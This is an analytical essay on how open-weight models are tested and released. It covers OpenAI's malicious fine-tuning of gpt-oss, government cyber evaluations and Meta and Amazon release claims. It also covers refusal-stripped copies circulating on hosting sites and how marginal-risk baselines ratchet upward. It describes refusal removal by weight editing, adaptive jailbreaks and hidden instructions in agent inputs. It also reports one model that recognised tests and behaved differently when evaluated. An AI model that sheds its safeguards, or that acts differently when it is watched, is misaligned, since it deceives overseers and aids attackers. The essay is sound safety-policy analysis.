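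Even careful testers can underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI writes in the model card that its cyber results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour and that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound. The claim about tampering is too strong, because tampering raises the lower bound, often by a lot, but gives an upper bound only if the tester is at least as capable as every future attacker.

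OpenAI had a fair argument that it was, since few groups in 2025 could match its training methods and an attacker with less skill would presumably get less out of the model. The argument is strongest for a small team working soon after the release, and weaker for groups with more data or money than OpenAI assumed. METR gives the example of a biology company that heavily retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI treated that case as outside the test.

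OpenAI lists several limits of its tests. Its training data was fairly small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The software around the model was simple, and other researchers had already improved results by having a model delegate parts of an attack to copies of itself. OpenAI also didn't train gpt-oss on the biology texts it had filtered out before pretraining. It had some reason to think this would achieve little, because o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training had included about twice as much of that material, did no better on biology. But this compares two different models, and nobody tested gpt-oss itself with the missing texts added.

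Extra attempts can also replace skill. OpenAI estimated that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional cyber challenges if it had 367 tries at each. So many failures would probably expose someone attacking a live network, but a person searching a private copy of open-source code for flaws could let the model keep trying overnight.

#### Tests that stand in for the real task

Most of OpenAI's biology tests asked harmless questions about skills an attacker would need, so the model may do better or worse on actual harmful tasks. Laboratory work is partly visual and gpt-oss handles only text, so its written answers could make it look more useful in a laboratory than it is. Tests on simulated networks without defenders may also overstate its ability. But a model that fails an examiner's troubleshooting question could still help a poorly trained person avoid an obvious mistake.

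OpenAI turned down a reviewer's recommendation to measure how much an open model adds when someone uses it only for the questions that a stronger closed model refuses. It answered that closed models hardly ever refused its harmless test questions, so the exercise wouldn't reveal much. This is true, but it is a limitation of the questions. Nearly all of OpenAI's tests avoided the requests that other models decline, which are the ones where a model without refusals is most valuable to an attacker.

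*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three ways of testing for misuse: automated tests, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model and another without it, and the difference in their results shows how much the model helped. This method comes closest to testing for OpenAI's definition of High, which depends on whether novices get meaningful help. The gpt-oss evaluation relied on the first two methods. The taxonomy calls the whole field methodologically immature, partly because testers often don't disclose how they ran their assessments.

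#### Results with a date on them

The weights of gpt-oss haven't changed since August 2025, but the software for running and training models has, so the same weights may now be more useful than when they were tested. OpenAI failed to improve the model with solutions from an early version of o3, which suggests that a better teacher model doesn't automatically help. But the models of late 2026 are far better teachers, and the 2025 result doesn't show whether they could improve gpt-oss. A developer that relies on a worst-case test should at least give its date and repeat it when training methods or tools improve noticeably.

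Comparisons between models go out of date even faster. When OpenAI began testing, the main open-weight rival to gpt-oss was DeepSeek's R1, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was somewhat better at biology. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI could report that gpt-oss didn't significantly advance the state of the art. gpt-oss was as dangerous as before, but releasing it would now add little to what other open models could already do. All of these models could still be harmful. OpenAI warns that open models could reach High capability through a series of releases, none of which makes a large jump.

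### Who ran such tests on open models in 2026

OpenAI's team presented *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, and by November its approach had appeared in guidance from China. Tse and colleagues wrote this framework for Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models. They say that developers need to run worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning before an open release, and should judge a model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it.

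Z.AI's own practice is harder to judge, because the framework's account of the GLM-5.3 release doesn't mention whether anyone fine-tuned the model to make it more dangerous. According to the framework, the company released the model in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested it in controlled settings, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

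Government institutes tested several of the strongest open models in 2026 but reported no fine-tuning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2, the better of the two, four months behind the best closed models on short cyber tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The lag was six to ten months in 2025. AISI says it probably underestimates the open models slightly because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

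Refusals had little effect on these results. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but complied after a few more tries. A refusal test would therefore be a poor measure of how dangerous such a model is, and removing its refusals would change little. We still don't know how much specialist training would add to its capabilities. In OpenAI's experiment, such training added almost nothing in cybersecurity, but general weakness at long tasks held gpt-oss back, and newer models are much better at those tasks.

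The institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.2 and the leading closed American models, whose outer safeguards the testers had switched off.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
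| Score on developing attacks from known browser flaws | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws that led to full control of the target, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it initial access, though the simulated network had no active defenders. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. A year earlier, o3 and every version of gpt-oss had failed on OpenAI's much smaller networks.

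The assessment ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model at the time. Moonshot later released the weights of the model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to TechInformed. Few outsiders could run worst-case fine-tuning on a model that big. FAR.AI's toolkit can remove refusals from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight high-end GPUs, and the team had to write separate code to fine-tune even the 405-billion-parameter Llama. The expense also limits attackers, and Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to misuse the largest models. But it also means the developer is one of the few parties able to run the test before release.

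## How open-weight release statements changed from Llama 2 to Amazon Ergo

Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 described how the company had trained its chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Within months, outside researchers had undone most of that training. By mid-2025, Meta was also reporting that it had assessed weapons risks, but FAR.AI found that Meta gave no methods or results.

OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous and tested the result before releasing the model in August 2025. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing the weights in October 2026. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and office work, on 1 December 2026, under a licence that forbids users from deliberately bypassing its safeguards. All three companies are American, and Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral may describe their own open models differently.

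### Two open releases and a closed one

Muse is the family of models behind Meta's AI assistant. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), Muse Spark Open is the 816-billion-parameter, open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. The table compares Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), with the abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The middle column shows what Meta wrote about a closed model in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026). A dash marks a question that matters less when the developer keeps the weights.

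| Question | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Muse Spark Contemplating (closed), June 2026 | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the developer claim? | The model "does not substantially advance the frontier" of open models | Meta's existing measures are "adequate safeguards" | The model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release" |
| What is the evidence? | Limited ability, and little added to what other open models can do | "state-of-the-art refusal", plus other "multi-layered mitigations" | "additional safety post-training" and "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" |
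| Does the claim cover altered copies? | Yes, OpenAI's results are for altered copies | – | The announcement doesn't specify |
| What does the developer write about fine-tuning? | OpenAI did its own "malicious fine-tuning" | – | Users can "further tune the model" |
| Did the developer test an altered copy? | Yes, in biology and cybersecurity | – | The announcement mentions no such test |

OpenAI's statement is more useful to someone worried about misuse, because it covers what an attacker could do with the weights. OpenAI also admits that gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with other open models, which it couldn't have learned from refusals alone.

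*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* ends its abstract with the hope that its method will guide estimates of harm from future open releases. Meta's announcement fourteen months later didn't mention using the method, but the announcement is short and refers readers to the model card for detailed results, so Meta may still have used it.

### What Meta's extra training can support

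Meta writes that open weights carry "their own considerations" and that it therefore gave Muse Spark Open more safety training. The value of that training depends on its type, which Meta doesn't describe in the announcement. Teaching Llama 2 to refuse partway through a harmful answer gave some protection against later fine-tuning, while adding more refusals didn't help against hostile training.

The phrase "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" is also hard to interpret. Filters and account bans don't come with a downloaded model, so by "safeguards" Meta probably meant the model's own refusals. The claim covers only the categories Meta measured, which the announcement doesn't list.

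The claim about thresholds could be stronger, depending on how Meta tested the model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. In its October announcement, Meta cites a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and says the assessment covered "the most severe risks". If Meta removed the refusals first and the model still lacked dangerous abilities, the result would support a claim that altered copies lack them too. If Meta left the refusals in place, the model may have passed only because it declined to answer. Because "met the thresholds" could describe either test, a buyer needs to know which one Meta ran.

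Meta also published the weights before its full evaluation report, which the announcement describes as "available soon". If Meta finds a problem while finishing the report, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Meta doesn't mention this in the announcement, but it promotes running the model at home on two Mac Studio desktop computers, where no hosting company would see how anyone used it.

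Meta plainly expected people to modify Muse Spark Open. It recommended TorchTitan, a PyTorch training tool, and on release day PyTorch announced support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Since even harmless training can weaken refusals, Meta could have fine-tuned the model on a typical coding dataset and published refusal rates before and after. This test would be much easier to run than a worst-case test, and ordinary customers would learn more from it about their own risk.

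### Which protections come with a download

Meta's statements about its closed models show how much changes when a company publishes weights. When Meta launched the first Muse Spark, it credited the model's strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered pretraining data, safety training and guardrails in the surrounding system. For cyber attacks and loss of control, Meta came closer to claiming inability, saying the model lacked the autonomous capability or dangerous tendencies needed to carry out the threats Meta had considered.

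Of these protections, only the data filtering might still help once someone alters a downloaded copy. If Muse Spark Open was also trained on filtered data, Meta could make a stronger claim about biology than it did in its announcement, though it would still have to test an altered copy.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says that the first Muse Spark complied with fewer requests for cyber misuse than comparable models. Meta also acknowledges that the model is susceptible to adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker adjusts prompts to the model's responses to get round its refusals, and to hidden instructions in material it reads while working as an agent. Meta says these weaknesses are subject to "ongoing mitigation and improvement", which it can provide only for a model on its own servers.

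Refusal results for this family also call for caution because the first Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model examined by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. It often described a scenario as a trap and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Apollo didn't measure refusals, and its finding may not apply to Muse Spark Open, but anyone who relies on that model's refusal rate should ask whether Meta checked for test recognition.

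### What Meta keeps closed

Meta's approach to releasing models has changed a lot since it launched the Llama family in 2023. Llama gave the company influence among outside developers, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models (Fortune, 2026). In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Since then, Meta has released some models openly and kept others closed.

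| Model | Release |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark Contemplating | June 2026, only inside Meta's assistant |
| Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | August 2026, open weights |
| Muse Wonder | Shortly before Muse Spark Open, closed |
| Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | October 2026, open weights |

Muse Wonder is the more advanced system. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) paraphrases Alexandr Wang, whom Meta brought in for its Superintelligence Labs, as telling Bloomberg that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. "Security" here could mean preventing misuse or protecting Meta's own technology. Either way, Wang was describing a general policy, not reporting a finding that Wonder is dangerous. Kitson adds that Meta has published no performance data for Wonder, so outsiders have little basis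 for judging whether releasing it would be riskier.

Meta also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, and outsiders can't easily separate that motive from fear of misuse. If fear of misuse did drive the decision, it would suggest that Meta doesn't trust refusal training to make a very capable model safe to publish. That would be a sensible conclusion from the research since 2023. But Meta would then need to explain why Muse Spark Open isn't capable enough to raise the same concern, and it couldn't do that by citing a high refusal rate.

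Zuckerberg also suggested on the *Sources* podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. Kitson contrasts this remark with Meta's own approach.

### Amazon's ban on bypassing safeguards

Amazon (2026) promotes Ergo's open weights as a way for customers to control their AI, including by customising it "with their own data". Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, explains that the licence lets users fine-tune, change, share and sell the model, as long as they include the licence with every copy and follow Amazon's acceptable use rules. Those rules ban fraud, attacks on other people's systems and deliberate circumvention of the model's safeguards.

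Developers of open-weight models have increasingly adopted licences that ban a standard list of uses, partly because it is hard to build a general-purpose model that can't be used in those ways. A ban may deter a company that could be sued, and it gives Amazon grounds to act against someone who breaks it. But it doesn't show how well Ergo refuses or how much work it takes to stop it refusing, and altered copies of the model work whether or not Amazon enforces the licence. On 2 December, the day after the release, Cornelißen reported that versions with the safeguards deliberately bypassed, which anyone would break the licence by using, were already circulating on Hugging Face, the site where Amazon had published the weights.

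The ban also covers only deliberate acts. A company that fine-tunes Ergo on its support tickets and accidentally weakens the refusals presumably hasn't broken the rule, even if the resulting model helps with fraud as readily as one that somebody altered on purpose.

To measure the safety gap, outside researchers have to remove a model's refusals, which the rule forbids if read literally. The licence allows research, but Cornelißen notes that the acceptable use rules always apply. A cautious university might therefore avoid testing how dangerous an altered Ergo is, while the rule is unlikely to deter someone who wants the model for crime. Amazon could solve this by giving safety researchers explicit permission to remove refusals.

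Other licence terms cover who carries the risk. Amazon says it hasn't intended, designed or tested Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, so a company that builds such a product does so at its own risk. Amazon requires human oversight, testing and notices to the product's users for important decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. These conditions are reasonable, and the testing requirement at least makes customers examine their own systems, but they don't provide evidence about whether Ergo refuses dangerous requests.

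According to Kitson, Meta published Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. Muse Spark Open has Meta's own licence, which sets commercial limits. A licence has little to do with how a model behaves, so this difference doesn't show that either model is better at refusing dangerous requests.

A licence can, however, affect how much evidence the public gets. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation requirements, but Kitson says the exemption covers only truly open-source models that pose no systemic risk. Cornelißen says that Ergo's licence doesn't count as open source, and the commercial limits on Muse Spark Open may disqualify that model too. If so, European law may require more documentation for these models than for a small model like Glimmer, though documentation is useful here only if it covers altered copies.

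### What would count as evidence for Ergo

Amazon's safety framework could produce better evidence than a licence. As the company described it for an earlier model, Nova Premier, the framework requires a risk assessment before every release. The assessment covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and the automation of AI research. If a model crosses a critical threshold, Amazon must add safeguards or pause deployment. For an open-weight model, the assessment should test the model with its refusals removed and not count filters that run only on Amazon's cloud service as safeguards.

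Amazon could also argue, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that its model adds little to what people can already download. Whether that is true depends on the test, according to Amazon's own results, which give the percentage of tasks each model solved at the first attempt.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private software engineering tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 28.1 |
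| DeepSWE, public coding tasks | 74.2 | 77.9 | 56.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, public coding tasks | 46.2 | 63.3 | 5.1 |

Amazon found that Ergo outperformed every other open model it tested on the private tasks. It considers these tasks the most objective measure because it kept their data out of training. Kimi K3.1 Pro led on both public tests. None of these tests measures how much a model would help an attacker, although programming skill is useful for finding and exploiting software flaws. Supporting a claim about Ergo's marginal risk would require comparing the same models on dangerous tasks, with refusals removed from all of them.

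## 2026: unrestricted copies in circulation and the dispute over what developers may claim

Altered copies of Ergo were online within a day of its release. People who want a model without refusals often no longer have to modify one themselves, because someone else has already done so and shared the result. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that one public site hosted more than 6,500 models in July that were labeled as having their safeguards removed. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 in May, compared with about 600 in 2024. NPR counted only models made by editing the weights, while the July figure includes other labels, so the two totals don't show how much the number grew between May and July.

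Most of these copies seem to have been made with weight edits like the one Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. A US counterterrorism research centre cited by NPR says edited models outnumber those altered in other ways.

Uploaders' labels are unverified, but some copies do work as described. Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, describes a test of 27 models in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). Two were publicly available copies without safety training, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests for help with terrorism.

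### What people do with them

The developer of one tool for removing guardrails told reporters that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total, according to *Free Software Easily Strips Guardrails From Meta, Google's Open AI Models*. These figures don't measure the number of users, because one person may download a model several times and another may download it out of curiosity and never use it.

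Nobody keeps a central record of what people ask models on their own computers, and NPR found only anecdotes. Some people on X said they had used altered models to make pornography. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. Someone on a cybercrime forum recommended a tool for removing a model's restrictions to a user who wanted help with scam calls. NPR also describes legitimate uses, such as security research and simulating terrorist plots for the police.

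There is some evidence of use on a larger scale. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, a January 2026 Reuters story by Vicens, describes research that found thousands of servers running open models outside the big platforms' controls. In hundreds of cases, someone had removed the guardrails. The research shows that people run such models, but not what they ask them for.

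Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI gave practical help. Hadley doesn't say how many involved altered models, and people have also planned violence with the help of ordinary chatbots. We therefore don't know how much of the harm depended on someone removing a model's refusals. It could be small, or investigators might be missing most of it.

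### Judging a model by what it can do without refusals

Some researchers argue that, because these copies exist, a developer who wants to claim that a release is low-risk must show that the model couldn't substantially help someone planning serious harm, even after hostile training. They reason that such a person will use the most helpful version available, which doesn't refuse, so the original's refusal rate measures a model this person has no reason to use. OpenAI's researchers took this view when they fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it.

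Hadley wants every developer of a leading open model to try removing its refusals before release and to publish the results. If the refusals are easy to remove and the model is very capable, he thinks the right response may be "a controlled release or none". He says he knows of no major open release with a published test of this kind. He may have overlooked OpenAI's test, or he may mean a narrower test of how hard refusals are to remove. Such tests are rare in any case. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

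The argument is stronger than it was in 2023, when a developer could reply that removing refusals took some skill with training software, so refusals still stopped most people. Now an attacker can download a copy with the refusals already removed. The newest models may also refuse little once their restrictions are removed. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic removed the safety restrictions from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

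Developers may never be able to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February that tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. If Anthropic can't rule this out after extensive testing, a smaller developer will struggle to do so for an open model of similar ability.

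For the most capable models, demanding proof of inability may therefore amount to demanding that developers not publish the weights. Hadley accepts that this could follow in some cases. But he also counts open models among the most valuable developments in the field, because they let organisations and countries run AI on their own machines and under their own laws.

### What default refusal still protects

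Many people use an open model as released, including teenagers, people in distress, and customers of companies that built a product on the published weights. None of them chose the model for its lack of refusals, and many would never look for an altered copy.

Hadley's results support this argument, although he wants removal tests. His team graded nearly 2,500 answers. When a request openly stated a harmful purpose, the models complied 17 percent of the time, far less often than the two altered copies did overall. Models with published weights can also have strong refusals. Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked alongside Anthropic's closed Claude as the safest in the test.

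The protection is inconsistent, though. Compliance rose to 42 percent when the same requests came with a claim to be doing research. In 15 percent of all answers, the model warned that the request was dangerous but still supplied the content. The test was a pilot that covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the team had listed, and each trial consisted of a single question and answer.

Refusals can still prevent much misuse when altered copies are in circulation, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people ask an open model for help with fraud. The original, which refuses 95 percent of the time, is used by 900 of them, and the other 100 use an altered copy that never refuses. The original helps 45 people and the altered copy helps 100, for a total of 145. If the original never refused either, the total would be 1,000.

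Raising the refusal rate to 99 percent would reduce the total only from 145 to 109, because most of the remaining help comes from the altered copy. If altered copies became convenient enough for 500 people to use them, the total would rise to 525, even if the original still refused 95 percent of requests. Default refusal can prevent a lot of harm from common crimes while altered copies stay obscure, but it may do very little to prevent a harm that needs only one capable and determined person.

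Defenders of open release also ask what would happen without it. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that from existing models and tools. A model that gives instructions anyone could find with a search engine may look alarming in a test but add little risk. They judged that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

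The NTIA, a technology policy agency in the US Commerce Department, reached a similar view in its 2024 report on open weights. It recommended collecting evidence and watching for risks instead of restricting release at that time. It also listed benefits that support open release. Open weights let people with fewer resources take part in AI research, reduce the power of a few large developers, and let users keep their data to themselves. In the *Public Safety* chapter, which covers weapons and cyber attacks, the agency acknowledged that open weights might increase the danger because they reach more people and are easy to copy.

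In early autumn 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that GLM-5.3 had about the same level of hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April. More than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have been more or less fine.

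A wave of serious software flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and that "fine" understated the turbulence ahead for anyone who hadn't expected it. He cited a website that the research group Epoch AI built using GLM-5.3, which could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. He noted that an attacker who finds such a flaw still has to get victims to the site.

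A month or two without a visible disaster is weak evidence that a release was safe, because victims may take much longer to discover a break-in and might never learn which model the attacker used. The October flaws are weak evidence of danger, since defenders also disclose flaws to get them fixed, and neither observation shows what difference GLM-5.3 made.

### Controls outside the weights

A third group argues that if anyone can remove a model's refusals and nobody can prove that it lacks dangerous capabilities, the most useful controls are outside the model, where a downloader can't edit them. These controls can apply before publication, on the sites that distribute models, at the companies that run them for customers, and in the systems that attackers target.

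Much of the technical case for this comes from Casper and colleagues. They recommend releasing models in stages, so that developers can see how people use a model before its release becomes permanent, and developing ways to trace copies afterwards. They recommend these alongside work on safer models, including filtered training data, tamper-resistant training and tests of altered copies. They say measures such as identity checks and incident reporting could be crucial but leave them outside the paper's scope.

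On 14 August, Z.ai began a staged release of GLM-5.3 and announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview further, giving it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

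The two-week delay left little time to fix software, and it doesn't seem to have produced strong refusals. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the result, though they also acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

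A developer could keep part of a model private for longer by running that part on its own servers and publishing only the rest. The two parts would have to communicate for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers have easily reconstructed small hidden parts of small models. Casper and colleagues also consider tying a model to particular hardware, which few users would have. A developer could instead encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, thousands of times too many for these methods.

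Hosting rules are easier to introduce but hard to apply consistently. The site with the 6,500 altered models bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. A model with its refusals removed wasn't necessarily designed for any of these. In October, the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for cyber attacks. Stokel-Walker found that other unrestricted models by the same person were still available in November, and the site didn't answer questions about the difference. If a host acts mainly on a model's description, an uploader can keep the same model online by changing the description.

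Even an imperfect rule may have some effect. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, acknowledges that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and distributing finished copies to everyone. In the fraud example, 100 people would use the altered copy if they had to make it themselves, and 500 would if they could download it. Hosts could also use software that identifies a copy's original model from its weights, though it wouldn't show whether someone altered the copy for a harmful purpose.

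Controls on the companies that run models may work better for the largest models. Few people can run a model with trillions of parameters at home, so most would need a provider. Hadley wants providers to check customers who run altered models at scale, but he warns that a provider in a permissive country could offer an unrestricted model to anyone with an account. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), which Casper co-wrote, also considers how mistakes by distributors and governments, as well as developers, could contribute to an attack.

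None of these controls affects someone who already has a copy of the model and a computer that can run it. The remaining defences against that person are patched software, alert banks and ordinary police work.

### Where the disagreement lies

Much of this dispute comes from people picturing different users. Those worried about impulsive users, petty fraudsters and vulnerable teenagers will value default refusal, because such users mostly use a model as they find it, but those worried about a weapons programme won't, because its staff can remove refusals or get a copy from someone who already has.

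Hadley worries most about individuals who radicalise themselves online. They may lack the skill to alter a model but be motivated enough to look for an altered one. He argues that many small pieces of help and encouragement can add up over a long conversation, even if no single answer tells the person how to carry out an attack. Testing a model with one question at a time would miss this cumulative effect.

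People also disagree about how much a strong open model adds, which depends partly on how close it is to the best closed ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model, released in June, as about level overall with a closed model from December 2025, and on cyber tasks with one from February 2026. GLM-5.3 followed two months later. Fasano and colleagues compare its ability to build complete attacks with that of Mythos Preview, which was then less than six months old.

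A lag of several months gives defenders some time to use stronger models to fix flaws before attackers get comparable ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that defenders have to guard every way in, because an attacker needs only one that works. It also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the short-term advantage. Lambert sees more of a balance, because defenders can use open models too.

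Developers cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and this is not in dispute. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts how Anthropic withdrew two models that it still controlled. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Z.ai could not have done the same for GLM-5.3 after people had downloaded the weights.

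People disagree about how much weight to give the fact that release is permanent. A developer that waits can still publish later, so uncertainty is a reason to wait. But waiting protects people from very little once an equally capable model is available without refusals, so someone who thinks such models are already available can accept that release is permanent and still favour it. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, disagrees. She thinks the benefits of models without safeguards don't outweigh the risks and the loss of control, 何 (2026) reports from Taiwan in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Arditi, whose research helped make the edits possible, wants a way to customise models that doesn't remove nearly every limit.

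### When the baseline moves

Marginal risk can be written as a difference between two situations:

$$M = R_{\text{with release}} - R_{\text{without release}}$$

Here *R* is the expected harm in each case. Both terms change over time, so a result from 2024 can't be applied to a model released in 2026. Kapoor and colleagues and the NTIA based their judgements on the models and evidence available to them. An open model that can build a working attack on a browser adds something that a search engine doesn't, even if the same comparison gave little cause for concern about Llama 2.

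Hadley's team compared its 27 models with a search engine. For each request, software ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time. Around a third of the models' answers gave real assistance beyond that. No human volunteers took part, so the study doesn't show whether people could have done more with the answers than with the search results. The finding still undermines the general claim that open models only repeat what people can find online.

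The choice of baseline matters just as much. GLM-5.3 added little ability beyond what Mythos Preview already had. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, so the relevant comparison for criminals was with the models they could use. By that measure, Fasano and colleagues judge that the release significantly increased what attackers could do. Anyone making a marginal-risk claim should therefore name the alternative and show that the people in question could get it.

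Comparing each model with the last one also creates a ratchet. Let *r*₀ be the risk from open models at some starting date and *r* with subscript *k* the risk after the *k*th release. If every developer accepts an increase of at most ε over what is already available, the total increase after *n* releases can still be as large as

$$r_n - r_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (r_k - r_{k-1}) \le n\varepsilon$$

If developers count an increase of under 5 points on some scale as small, twelve releases that each add 4 points would add 48 in total. Every developer could still truthfully report that its own model made little difference. OpenAI gave a warning of this kind when it released gpt-oss. Each release also becomes part of the next developer's baseline, so the most careless developer can lower the standard for everyone else.

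Closed models can enter the same cycle. After people bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the company checked whether they had gained any new capabilities. According to the security expert Alex Stamos's summary of the company's account in *Fable 6*, they had gained none that many other models, including Chinese ones, didn't already offer. That may well be correct, and it is relevant to how much harm the failure caused. But a developer of open weights could then point to Fable 5 in its defence, and both comparisons could be accurate while the overall danger grew.

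One way to keep the baseline from rising with each new release is to fix it at a set date. A developer could report the increase in dangerous capability since January 2024, for example, as well as the increase over last month's best model. It could also set a ceiling on dangerous capability that applies whatever competitors have released. However, a developer at the ceiling might withhold a useful model while people download an equally dangerous one from a competitor. A government might accept that drawback when a single company wouldn't. Even then, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cautions that developers often struggle to agree on a shared baseline.

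### Four sentences a developer might publish

The following sentences are invented, but each resembles something that a developer of an open model might want to write.

No test described so far could support the claim **"This model is safe,"** because it doesn't specify a user, a harm or a version of the weights. FAR.AI's safety-gap measurements of Llama 3 show that a high refusal rate doesn't imply safety. The claim might still be true of a small model that knows very little, but the developer would have to test the model's abilities to show that.

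Readers will apply the claim "this model refuses dangerous requests" to anything with the model's name, including the copy on a customer's server and the altered one on a hosting site. The ten-example experiments of 2023 show that the claim is false for copies that someone has deliberately altered, and the work on ordinary fine-tuning shows that it may be false for a company's customised version. It can also be too strong for the original model. In Hadley's pilot, models fully refused only 57 percent of the time, although every request was harmful and nobody repeated a request.

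"Even after hostile training, this model could not help a novice create a known biological weapon" is the right kind of claim for open weights because it covers altered copies, but it needs a full argument to support it. In their 2024 work on safety cases, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues ask a developer to begin by defining the system, the setting in which people will use it and the outcomes that count as unacceptable. The developer then has to justify its assumptions about that setting. For open weights, those assumptions must allow for any machine, added tools and further training that a realistic attacker could afford.

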